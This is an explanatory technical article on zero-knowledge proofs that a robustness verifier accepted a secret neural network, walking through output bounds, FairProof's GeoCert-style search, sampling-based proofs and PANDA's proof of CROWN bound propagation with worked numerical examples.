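# Zero-knowledge proofs that a robustness verifier accepted a hidden neural network

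## What a robustness verifier decides and what a zero-knowledge proof adds

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers fix during training. Small changes to an input, such as noise in an image or a typing error in a medical record, sometimes change the output sharply. A robustness verifier is a program that uses the weights to try to prove that this cannot happen for any input in a stated region. But the people who want this assurance are often outside the organisation that owns the network, and the owner will not share the weights.

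*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes verifying a network's robustness and keeping its weights secret as inherently in tension. Owners want secrecy partly because they treat the weights as intellectual property. According to *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), anyone who holds the weights can also mount more sophisticated attacks on the network and may learn something about its training data. The paper gives the example of a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk levels, where publishing the weights could expose health records and breach American privacy law.

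An outside auditor who inspects the weights in confidence looks like the natural compromise. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models (2024)* argues that such auditors are rarely practical, because an audit is expensive, needs rare expertise and strong security, and often no candidate has the trust of both sides. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for one. The owner runs the robustness verifier in private, then proves to the outsider by cryptographic means that the run succeeded. The owner is the prover and the outsider the checker. (Cryptography papers call the checker "the verifier", which has nothing to do with the robustness verifier.)

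### Local robustness and output bounds

Each layer of a standard neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input x, the last layer of a classifier outputs a vector f(x) with one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

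A network is locally robust at an input x0 with radius ε if it assigns every input within distance ε of x0 the same class as x0. Distance here usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, so these inputs fill a box. In an image, for example, each pixel value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. If the network assigns x0 to class c, local robustness means that f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every other class t and every x in the box. Song and colleagues require a strict inequality, which also rules out ties.

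A more general claim has the form

C·f(x) ≤ u for every x in the box,

where C is a matrix and u a vector that the parties choose. This is an output bound. Each row of C forms a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and the matching entry of u caps that sum. Local robustness follows by a particular choice of C. For each rival class t, take a row with 1 in position t, −1 in position c and zeros elsewhere, and set the cap to 0. The row then reads f_t(x) − f_c(x) ≤ 0. With three classes, of which the first is the predicted one, the rows are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).

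Other choices of C express other claims. A row with a single 1 caps one output, such as the dose a network recommends. The region can also cover a wide range of inputs instead of the small box around one input used for local robustness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

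### Why samples cannot settle the question, and why exact answers are slow

People usually examine a network by running it on test inputs. This can refute a robustness claim by finding a failure, but it can't prove the claim, because the box contains too many inputs to try them all. If 1,000 random inputs from the box all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the box fails, but an attacker will search for any inputs that fail. Probabilistic evidence is still useful, and *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) gives a cryptographic protocol for a probabilistic claim, but such a claim is weaker than a statement about every input.

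A program can also settle the question exactly. Each ReLU either passes a positive input through unchanged or turns a negative input into zero. Once the program has fixed which case applies to every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and the program can use linear programming, which has fast algorithms, to determine whether any input in the box breaks the claim. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and each of the aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues avoided most of the case splits in practice and handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could, but they also stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

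Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Sälzer and Lange study whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set. Robustness fits this form because a robustness claim fails exactly when some input in the box leads to a wrong class. To show that the problem is hard, they translate a logical formula into a network. Small groups of neurons imitate "not" and "or", another group restricts the inputs to true or false values, and a final sum reaches its maximum only if every clause of the formula is true. A program that could always answer quickly for the network could therefore also quickly solve 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for such formulas and a standard hard problem. The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of activations. Sälzer and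 Lange show that if this number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

A failure is also easier to check than robustness, because one run of the network on the offending input confirms it. No single input can establish robustness, and if every true robustness claim had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which few theorists believe. This matters for zero-knowledge proofs because the computation they require grows with the amount of reasoning they cover.

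Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every query. An incomplete verifier is faster but lacks that guarantee. Any claim it proves is true, but it may fail to prove other true claims. Song and colleagues' protocol therefore has two possible outcomes, "robust" and "unknown". In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain that incomplete methods that need less computation give looser bounds and so prove fewer true claims. They report that these methods can handle networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers.

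Most incomplete verifiers rely on bound propagation, which starts from the box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the values in the network cannot exceed. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks (2026)* states the general principle that the computed set at each layer contains every value the network can reach there, and usually some that it cannot. If the whole computed set at the output satisfies the claim, the claim holds. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. The true maximum is 1. Each neuron can reach 1 on its own, so adding their separate limits gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the true claim that the output is at most 1.5. A more precise method bounds each neuron by a linear function of x instead of a constant. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at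 most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 1, which proves the claim. CROWN, the 2018 algorithm on which several of the private protocols are based, uses linear bounds of this kind.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before proving anything, the owner has to fix which network the proof is about. Otherwise, the owner could run the robustness verifier on a different network that passes more easily. For example, Singh and colleagues describe a classifier that gives every input the same class, which is perfectly robust but useless. The owner fixes the network by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the weights. According to Zhong and colleagues, the commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the owner cannot later produce different weights that match it.

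A zero-knowledge proof then concerns a public statement and some secret data, called the witness, that makes the statement true. The prover uses both to produce the proof; the checker sees only the statement and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Such a system must have three properties:

- Completeness: if the witness is valid, the checker accepts an honestly made proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can make the checker accept.
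- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the fact that a valid one exists.

Soundness protects the checker and zero knowledge protects the owner. Neither depends on the good faith of the other party or on an auditor.

### Arithmetic inside a proof

Proof systems work on constraints rather than ordinary programs, so the prover must first express the computation as equations and table lookups over a finite field. The field is the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. The witness assigns a value to each variable, and the proof shows that these values satisfy all the constraints.

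Addition and multiplication are easy to express as constraints. In one widely used format, each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums to equal a third weighted sum. Multiplying two secret numbers takes one constraint, and additions fit inside the weighted sums, so they need no extra constraints. Most of the work in a neural network, and in bound propagation, is matrix multiplication, which consists only of additions and multiplications.

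Comparisons are harder because a finite field has no order. If p is 101, then −1 and 100 are the same element, and 60 + 60 equals 19. No simple equation can express that a number is negative. Designers handle this with a lookup, a constraint that a secret value appears in a public table. To give a range proof, which proves that a number lies between l and r, the prover shows that the number appears in the table l, l + 1, …, r. To prove a ReLU, the prover shows that the pair of input and output appears in a table of all pairs (z, max(0, z)). Lookups also work for curved activations such as the sigmoid, whose exponential has no convenient form in field arithmetic. The table for 14-bit values has 16,384 rows.

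A table cannot list every real number in a range, and the field contains only integers, so the prover quantizes each real number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 1,024, the weight 0.7321 becomes 750. The product of two such integers includes the scale twice, so the prover must divide by the scale and round again after a multiplication. Accumulated rounding errors can put a computed bound on the wrong side of the true one, which could invalidate the guarantee.

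Division also shows how a missing constraint breaks a proof system. To divide v by 16, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r with v = 16q + r, and a range proof that r lies between 0 and 15. For v = 1,000, the only solution is q = 62 and r = 8. Without the range proof, q = 5 and r = 920 also satisfy the equation, so a dishonest prover could shrink an inconvenient bound at will. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, note that attackers have exploited missing constraints of this kind to forge transactions in deployed systems.

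The safeguards require a lot of computation. Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which proving an ordinary run of a network takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself. They also found that standard tools insert many checks that the other constraints already imply. Their program removed 25.5% of the constraints on average, without making it possible to cheat, and cut proving time by a third.

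### The statement that the protocols prove

With these parts in place, one can write down the statement behind zero-knowledge robustness proofs. Individual protocols vary the details, but the common form is this:

*The prover knows weights that match the published commitment, and the robustness verifier, run on those weights and on the box of radius ε around x0, establishes that C·f(x) ≤ u.*

The checker sees the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers and its activation functions), the input x0, the radius ε, the claimed bound given by C and u, and the commitment. The weights stay secret. All the intermediate bounds that the robustness verifier computes also stay secret, because they reveal information about the weights. In the first layer, for example, the gap between a neuron's upper and lower bounds equals 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights,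 so anyone who saw the bounds could calculate that sum.

Publishing the architecture is a design decision. According to Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), checkers relied on a published architecture because there was no compact way to commit to a whole network. They have since offered a remedy in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (2026). Zhong and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to pad the network with dummy layers and weights so that its published dimensions differ from the real ones.

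Much of the earlier work proves that a network gave a particular output, not that a robustness verifier accepted the network. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021), for example, lets a model's owner prove that a prediction came from that model. The claim proved is y = f(x; W), for one input x and secret weights W. This rules out a fabricated prediction, but it doesn't show what the network would do if a single pixel changed.

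A proof that a robustness verifier accepted the network covers infinitely many inputs, but only those in the stated box and only for the stated bound. Without a proof, the checker learns little, because the network may violate the bound, or the verifier, being incomplete, may have failed to establish a bound that holds.

No robustness verifier decides whether the network is safe. Safety would first have to be expressed as a set of input regions and output bounds, and for most uses of a network nobody knows how to do that. Zhong and colleagues say their certificates do not establish overall safety. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same class would pass every test of local robustness, even if it labelled every patient in a hospital low-risk.

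## FairProof: exact robustness proofs for very small networks

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first working system that proves a robustness claim about a secret network. In a typical use, a bank's network decides on a customer's loan application. Along with the decision, the customer receives a number that measures how fairly the network treats similar applicants, and a zero-knowledge proof that the number is correct. The system has only worked on networks with about ten neurons, so it is mostly of historical interest. But later systems still use its main idea, which is to do the computationally intensive search in private and prove only that the result is right.

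### From fairness to robustness

FairProof uses individual fairness, which requires that similar people get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues measure similarity by the straight-line distance between two people's features, ignoring sensitive features such as gender. The network is ε-fair towards an applicant x* if everyone whose non-sensitive features lie within distance ε of the applicant's gets the same decision as the applicant, regardless of their sensitive features. The certificate is a value of ε, and a larger value is a stronger guarantee.

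This is almost local robustness, except that the region is a ball instead of a box and the sensitive features can take any value. Since a sensitive feature has only a few possible values, the bank can treat each value separately. It sets gender to female and finds how far the other features can move before the decision changes, then does the same for male. The smaller of the two radii becomes the certificate. With several sensitive features, the bank needs one robustness calculation for every combination of their values.

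The reduction also needs a check that the published algorithm leaves out. Suppose a network approves every man and rejects every woman. With gender held fixed, the decision never changes, so both radii are unlimited even though the network discriminates against every woman. To rule this out, the bank would also have to prove that the applicant gets the same decision under each value of the sensitive feature. This check would add little work, and its omission doesn't affect the robustness proof for each separate value.

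### Linear regions

An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off. All the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the network is a linear function. While the earlier neurons keep their states, each neuron switches at a flat surface, so every region has flat walls, called facets. Crossing a facet normally switches exactly one neuron.

The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest class scores tie. Within one region the scores are linear, so the tied inputs there also form a flat surface, called a boundary facet.

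For example, take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2). Let the predicted class lead its only rival by 3 − 2h₁ − h₂. The lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 divide the plane into four regions:

| Neurons that are on | Lead of the predicted class | Where the lead reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3 | nowhere |
| h₁ | 5 − 2x₁ | x₁ = 2.5 |
| h₂ | 5 − x₂ | x₂ = 5 |
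| both | 7 − 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ = 7 |

### Searching for the nearest decision boundary

One could compute the distance from x* to every boundary facet and take the smallest, but the number of facets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. FairProof instead adapts GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan and colleagues published in 2019, which works outwards from x*:

1. Find the region that contains x* and list its facets with their distances from x*.
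2. Take the nearest facet off the list.
3. If it is a boundary facet, stop. Its distance is the radius.
4. Otherwise, cross it. If the region on the other side is new, add that region's facets to the list. Return to step 2.

In the example, let x* be the point (0, 0), where both neurons are off. The list starts with x₁ = 1 at distance 1 and x₂ = 2 at distance 2. The search crosses the nearer facet into the region where only h₁ is on, and adds two facets to the list. One is the boundary facet x₁ = 2.5, at distance 2.5. The other is the part of the line x₂ = 2 to the right of x₁ = 1, whose nearest point is (1, 2), at distance 2.24. The search next crosses the facets at distances 2 and 2.24 and reaches the other two regions, whose boundary facets are 5 and 3.20 away. The nearest facet left on the list is now the boundary facet at 2.5, so the search stops. No input closer than 2.5 to x* changes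 the class.

The answer is correct because a straight line from x* to any closer tie would pass through closer facets, and the search has already processed all of those. In a larger network, the search usually stops long before it has visited every region.

Yadav and colleagues replaced the exact distance from x* to a facet with the distance from x* to the whole flat surface that contains the facet. A facet has edges, so finding the exact distance means solving an optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation to prove. If the surface is a·x = b, its distance from x* is |b − a·x*| / ‖a‖, which takes only simple arithmetic. The surface contains the facet, so it can't be further from x* than the facet is. In the example, the boundary facet in the region where both neurons are on is 3.20 away, while the line that contains it is 3.13 away.

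The reported radius is therefore a lower bound on the true radius. GeoCert is exact, so it is a complete verifier, but FairProof's version is incomplete. Unlike bound propagation, FairProof's version still works through the network's exact linear regions.

### What the bank proves

Before any customer arrives, the bank commits to its weights, works out all the regions, and finds one representative point inside each region and one on each facet. None of this search for regions and points happens inside a proof. When a customer sends x*, the bank runs the GeoCert-style search in private and then proves five kinds of fact about the regions it visited:

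- **Starting region.** Running the committed network on x* gives a certain activation pattern, and that pattern and the weights give the region's facets.
- **Distances.** Each listed distance follows from the formula above.
- **Neighbours.** Each new region comes from the committed network, differs from the previous one in exactly one neuron, and shares the crossed facet with it.
- **Boundary.** The facets that the search crossed are not boundary facets, and the last one is.
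- **Order.** Each facet was the nearest on the list when the search took it.

The bank also proves that the certificate is no larger than the radius for every value of the sensitive features, and that the network made the decision the customer received.

Checking these facts takes far fewer constraints than repeating the search. Constraints have a fixed form and can't depend on the path a search takes, so a direct translation would have to compute all the regions for every customer. The five checks involve only the regions that the search visited. Finding a representative point on a facet means solving a system of inequalities, but once the bank supplies the point, confirming it takes one matrix multiplication and some comparisons. The proof also doesn't need the sorted list of facets, because the bank can show that a facet was the nearest by comparing its distance with those of the others.

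The boundary check matters most when the search crosses a facet. A dishonest bank could inflate the certified radius if it could pass off a boundary facet as an ordinary one and continue the search. The representative point prevents this. With two classes, as in all of Yadav and colleagues' datasets, the scores are equal at every point of a boundary facet, so a single point with unequal scores proves that the facet is not a boundary facet. Stopping the search too early would only lower the bank's own certified radius.

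The proof isn't perfectly zero-knowledge, because it reveals how many facets the search went through, which gives the customer a rough idea of how densely the regions are packed around x*. The certificate is also a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so customers who pooled many certificates could begin to map that boundary. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that people might game the system, either to make an unfair model look fair or to expose the weights. A protocol that confirms a radius agreed in advance reveals less.

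### Times in 2024

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on three standard datasets: Adult (incomes), Credit (loan defaults), and German (loan applications). The sensitive feature was gender in Adult and Credit, and foreign-worker status in German. They ran the tests on an Intel i9 processor without parallel computation and averaged the times over 100 random test points.

| Dataset | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Online proving (minutes) | Offline proving (minutes) | Facets processed |
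|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 and 2 | 4.90 | 3.61 | 40 |
| German | 2 and 4 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Credit | 4 and 2 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 28 |
| Credit | 2 and 4 | 2.08 | 1.11 | 25 |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 3.94 | 1.72 | 41 |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 3.94 | 1.34 | 38 |

Online proving happens after the customer sends x*. Offline proving covers facts that don't depend on x*, such as which facets belong to a region, so the bank can do it in advance. Proving time depends more on the number of facets than on the number of neurons, because the bank repeats most of the checks at every facet. The boundary check takes the longest. Checking a proof takes seconds, and the proof for the smaller German network is 43.5 KB. The implementation leaves out the commitment to the weights, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a solved problem, so a complete system would need somewhat more computation.

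They also tested whether the certificates distinguish fair networks from unfair ones. They labelled networks fair if they were trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and that earlier research had linked to fairness, and unfair if they were trained without it. On Adult, the average certificate was 20.26 for the networks labelled fair and 0.51 for those labelled unfair. However, the labels are not based on any measured discrimination. The features are in units of standard deviations, so with a certificate of 20, an applicant's age alone could change by 20 standard deviations without changing the decision, and the network may be giving nearly everyone the same answer.

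### The 2026 rerun

Zhong and colleagues reran FairProof in 2026 to compare it with their own system, PANDA. Yadav and colleagues had never released the code for the offline phase, so Zhong and colleagues wrote their own version and validated it against the released example. On the Adult network with layers of 8 and 2 neurons, FairProof took 9.2 seconds offline and 56.8 seconds online. Checking the 19.1 KB proof took 0.02 seconds. The online time is about a quarter of the 2024 average, but the two aren't directly comparable because Zhong and colleagues used a different processor and ran only one test on this network.

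They then tried FairProof on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For the smallest network, which had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the offline phase took 1,908 seconds, or about 32 minutes. Four of the five online runs exceeded the one-hour limit, and the fifth ran out of memory with 512 GiB available. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the offline phase did not finish in 12 hours. PANDA can prove claims about all of these networks.

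This comparison warrants some caution because the designers of a competing system ran it, and especially because they wrote part of the code themselves. A better offline phase might well be several times faster, but that would not help much with larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

The Adult network has 10 hidden neurons, so it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation patterns. The smallest MNIST network has 20, which allows up to 1,048,576 patterns, and adding a second hidden layer of the same size raises the limit to about 1.1 trillion. With 1,024 neurons, the limit has 309 digits.

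Some patterns may not occur. If the input had only two dimensions, the 20 neurons of the smallest MNIST network would divide the plane with 20 lines, making at most 211 regions. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions, 20 flat surfaces can produce all 1,048,576 regions. The offline phase has to work through every region. The online search visits only those near x*, but if the switching surfaces of m neurons pass close to x*, they can divide the space around it into as many as 2ᵐ regions.

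For very large networks, Yadav and colleagues suggest proving fairness for only the final layers, and leave this to future work. That would be a weaker claim, because it would cover small changes in the values that enter the final layers, but a small change in the network's input might cause a large change in those values.

### Proving a random sample instead

Han's 2025 honours thesis at Emory University avoids the exponential growth in another way. It builds on FairProof and GeoCert but replaces the search with ordinary runs of the network on random inputs. In experiments on synthetic networks, the method distinguished fair models from unfair ones, and the time to check a proof stayed constant.

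A protocol of this kind can start with the owner committing to the weights. The n inputs to test are then drawn from the region around x0 using verifiable randomness, which means random numbers that come with evidence that nobody chose them. For each input, the owner proves that the committed network gives the same class as at x0. The randomness has to be verifiable because an owner who could choose the inputs would pick ones that pass. It also has to come after the commitment, or the owner could adjust the weights to suit the sample.

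Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the region. The chance that n independent, uniformly random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were 3/n or more, a clean run would happen at most one time in twenty, so the checker can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. For 1,000 passes, this gives the earlier figure of 0.3%, and for 10,000 it gives 0.03%.

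This method works for any network and activation function for which the owner can prove ordinary forward passes, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. But the limit on the failure rate falls slowly as the owner proves more passes, and getting it below one in a million takes about 3 million of them.

The 95% figure also depends on the owner getting only one attempt. A network with a failure rate of 3/n passes about one time in twenty, so an owner who can secretly discard bad results and draw new inputs will pass after about 20 attempts on average. In FairProof, a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, even if a bank with realistic computing power tries repeatedly.

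Even an honestly drawn sample can miss a serious weakness. For example, an image classifier might fail only when ten particular pixels are all in the brightest tenth of their permitted range. An attacker who knows this can cause a failure by brightening those pixels, but the failures fill only one ten-billionth of the region. A sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly miss them, and finding one with 95% probability would take about 30 billion passes through the network.

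## PANDA: proving a run of the CROWN verifier

PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues developed at Yale and the University of Illinois, proves a run of CROWN, so it doesn't have to work through a network's linear regions one at a time. CROWN is a bound-propagation algorithm that encloses each activation function between two straight lines. These lines let it bound the network's output over the whole box with matrix arithmetic, but the algorithm is incomplete.

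CROWN is also easier to express as constraints than FairProof's search, because it performs the same sequence of matrix operations on every network with a given architecture. Only the choice of lines varies from neuron to neuron, and PANDA handles that choice separately.

### An example that intervals cannot settle

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons receive

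z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the class scores are ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). At x0 = (1, 0.5) the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first class. The owner wants to prove local robustness with ε = 0.4. This means that the margin

g = ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

must stay at or below 0 while x₁ ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The simplest form of bound propagation computes a separate interval for each value:

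- z₁ lies between 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, and so does ReLU(z₁).
- z₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, so ReLU(z₂) lies between 0 and 1.3.

The margin is therefore at most 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which doesn't prove the claim.

The claim is true, however. Where z₂ is positive, the margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most −0.2. Where z₂ is zero or negative, the margin is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at most −0.7. The true maximum is therefore −0.2. Interval bounds are too loose to show this because they combine the largest ReLU(z₂), 1.3, with the smallest ReLU(z₁), 0.7, although the first requires x₁ = 1.4 and the second requires x₁ = 0.6.

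### Two lines around each activation

CROWN avoids this mistake by expressing every bound as a linear function of the inputs, so that x₁ has the same value wherever it appears. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the algorithm. If an activation σ receives an input between l and r, CROWN picks a relaxation, which is a pair of lines that satisfy

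a_L·z + b_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ a_U·z + b_U for every z from l to r.

For ReLU there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) equals z on the whole interval, so both lines are z. If r ≤ 0, both lines are 0. If l < 0 < r, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (r, r), with slope r/(r − l) and intercept −l·r/(r − l). The lower line in this case passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1.

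CROWN sets the lower slope to 1 if r ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and ReLU. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. On ReLU networks with four and seven layers and 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's choice increased the radius they could prove by 19% to 26%.

In the example, z₁ is always positive, so both of its lines are z₁. The interval for z₂ runs from −0.3 to 1.3, so the upper line has slope 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and intercept 0.3 × 0.8125 = 0.24375:

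ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.8125·z₂ + 0.24375.

The lower line for ReLU(z₂) is z₂, because 1.3 is greater than 0.3.

### Carrying the lines back to the input

To bound the values in some layer, CROWN starts from that layer and works backwards to the input. It maintains a matrix A and a vector d such that the values it is bounding are at most A times the current layer's values, plus d. For layer k, it starts with that layer's weights and added vector:

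A = W⁽ᵏ⁾, d = b⁽ᵏ⁾.

For the last layer, m, it multiplies both by the matrix C from the claim C·f(x) ≤ u, so that A = C·W⁽ᵐ⁾ and d = C·b⁽ᵐ⁾. It then repeats three steps for each earlier layer:

1. **Split by sign.** A₊ = max(A, 0) keeps the positive entries of A and A₋ = min(A, 0) keeps the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere.
2. **Relax the activation.** d ← d + A₊·b_U + A₋·b_L, and A ← A₊·diag(a_U) + A₋·diag(a_L).
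3. **Substitute the layer's formula.** d ← d + A·b, and A ← A·W, where W and b belong to the earlier layer.

Here a_U, b_U, a_L and b_L hold the slopes and intercepts of that layer's lines, and diag(a) is the matrix with the entries of a on its diagonal. The split is necessary because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, an upper bound on −ReLU(z₁) needs a lower line for ReLU(z₁).

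At the input, the bound is linear in x, and its largest value over the box is

A₊·(x0 + ε) + A₋·(x0 − ε) + d,

with ε added to or subtracted from every coordinate. Each input with a positive coefficient takes its largest permitted value, and each input with a negative coefficient takes its smallest. For lower bounds, CROWN exchanges the upper and lower lines in step 2 and takes the smallest value at the end.

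In the example, the first layer's matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the last layer passes the two ReLU values through unchanged, and both added vectors are zero. The margin corresponds to C = (−1, 1) and u = 0, so the calculation runs as follows:

- **Start.** A = (−1, 1) and d = 0.
- **Split.** A₊ = (0, 1) and A₋ = (−1, 0).
- **Relax.** The first neuron uses its lower line, z₁, and the second its upper line, so A = (−1, 0.8125) and d = 0.24375.
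- **Substitute.** A = (−1 + 0.8125, −1 − 0.8125) = (−0.1875, −1.8125), and d stays at 0.24375.
- **Worst case.** Both coefficients are negative, so the maximum is at x = (0.6, 0.1), where the bound is −0.1125 − 0.18125 + 0.24375 = −0.05.

CROWN has proved that g ≤ −0.05, so the network is robust on this box. This bound is 0.15 above the true maximum, entirely because of the line above ReLU(z₂). At the worst corner, ReLU(z₂) is 0.5, but the line's height is 0.65.

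The matrix C also contributes to this result, because it lets PANDA bound the difference between the class scores directly. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives a better result than the basic version in their paper, which bounds each score separately. Here the basic version would give 1.3 for the second class and 0.7 for the first, and would fail in the same way as intervals.

For ε from 0.25 to 0.5, the upper limit on the margin is 4ε − 1 from intervals and 3ε − 1.25 from CROWN, while the true maximum is 2ε − 1. Intervals therefore prove robustness up to a radius of 0.25 and CROWN up to about 0.417, while the true limit is 0.5. At ε = 0.45, for example, the network is robust but CROWN cannot prove it. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN repeatedly with different values of ε to find the largest radius they could prove. The owner can do this search in private and then prove only the final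 run.

In a deeper network, CROWN needs a backward pass for every layer, because it can't choose a neuron's lines until it has an interval for that neuron's input. With m layers of n neurons each, the number of operations grows in proportion to m²n³, rather than exponentially as in FairProof.

A proof that CROWN accepted a network is useful only if CROWN's reasoning is valid. The argument that it is valid is short, since every step replaces a quantity with something at least as large. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, which documents a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes a machine-checked theorem that CROWN's linear bounds contain the true output of a two-layer network, like the one in the example, for every input in the box.

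### What the owner proves

After the two parties agree on the claim and the architecture, the owner runs CROWN privately in integer arithmetic and keeps a transcript. The transcript contains every version of A and d, their positive and negative parts, the interval for every neuron, the slopes and intercepts of all the lines, and the scales used for rounding. The owner commits to the weights and the transcript, then proves that the entries are consistent with each other.

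For the example, the owner would have to prove the following constraints. The numbers are visible here only for illustration.

| Step | What the constraint establishes | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the first layer | W splits into its positive part, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its negative part, with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1) | Lookup |
| Intervals | The weights and the box give 0.7 to 2.3 for z₁ and −0.3 to 1.3 for z₂ | Matrix equation |
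| Lines | The lines for ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) are valid on those intervals | ReLU test, described below |
| Start | C times the last layer's weights is (−1, 1), and d = 0 | Matrix equation |
| Signs | (−1, 1) splits into (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | Lookup |
| Relaxation | A = (−1, 0.8125) and d = 0.24375 | Matrix equation |
| Substitution | A = (−0.1875, −1.8125) and d = 0.24375 | Matrix equation |
| Signs at the input | The positive part of A is (0, 0) and the negative part is A itself | Lookup |
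| Worst case | The upper bound is −0.05 | Matrix equation |
| Claim | 0 − (−0.05) is not negative | Range proof |
| Rounding | Each rescaled number has a remainder in the permitted range | Matrix equation and range proof |

All of these constraints are necessary. Without the sign check at the input, for example, a dishonest owner could treat the coefficients −0.1875 and −1.8125 as positive. The calculation would then use the corner (1.4, 0.9) instead of (0.6, 0.1) and give an upper bound of −1.65, below the true maximum of −0.2.

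A value that appears in several constraints must also be the same in all of them. If the owner could use one matrix W to compute the intervals and another for the substitution, each equation might hold even though the result was meaningless. PANDA prevents this by using the same commitment wherever a value recurs, or by proving that two committed values are equal. The checker uses the public information to determine which proofs the submission should contain, and rejects the whole submission if any are missing, duplicated or out of place.

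The constraints describe rounded integers rather than real numbers, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding always preserves the guarantee.

### Proving the matrix equations

PANDA proves CROWN's matrix multiplications with a protocol from *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013). The protocol extends the matrices to polynomials and tests them at random points, which lets a checker confirm a product without repeating the multiplication.

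The substitution step in the example multiplies A = (−1, 0.8125) by the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The owner claims that the product is (−0.1875, −1.8125). Treat the two entries of the product as the values at 0 and 1 of a linear function, which is −0.1875 − 1.625y. The checker picks a random y, say 3, where this function equals −5.0625. Extending each row of W in the same way and evaluating it at 3 gives 1 for the first row and −5 for the second. If the product is correct, then

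(−1)·1 + 0.8125·(−5) = −5.0625,

which holds. The checker has now reduced a claim about a whole row of numbers to a claim about one sum.

A method called the sum-check protocol confirms the sum. The two terms come from positions 0 and 1, and the owner extends these positions to a variable k as well. The entries of A become −1 + 1.8125k, and the two row values become 1 − 6k. Their product is

G(k) = −1 + 7.8125k − 10.875k².

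The owner sends G, and the checker confirms that G(0) + G(1) = −5.0625. The checker then picks a random k, say 2, where G equals −28.875. The extension of A equals 2.625 there and the extension of W equals −11, so their product is also −28.875. The owner proves the values 2.625 and −11 by opening the commitments at the chosen points, which means proving what each committed polynomial equals at one point without revealing the rest of it.

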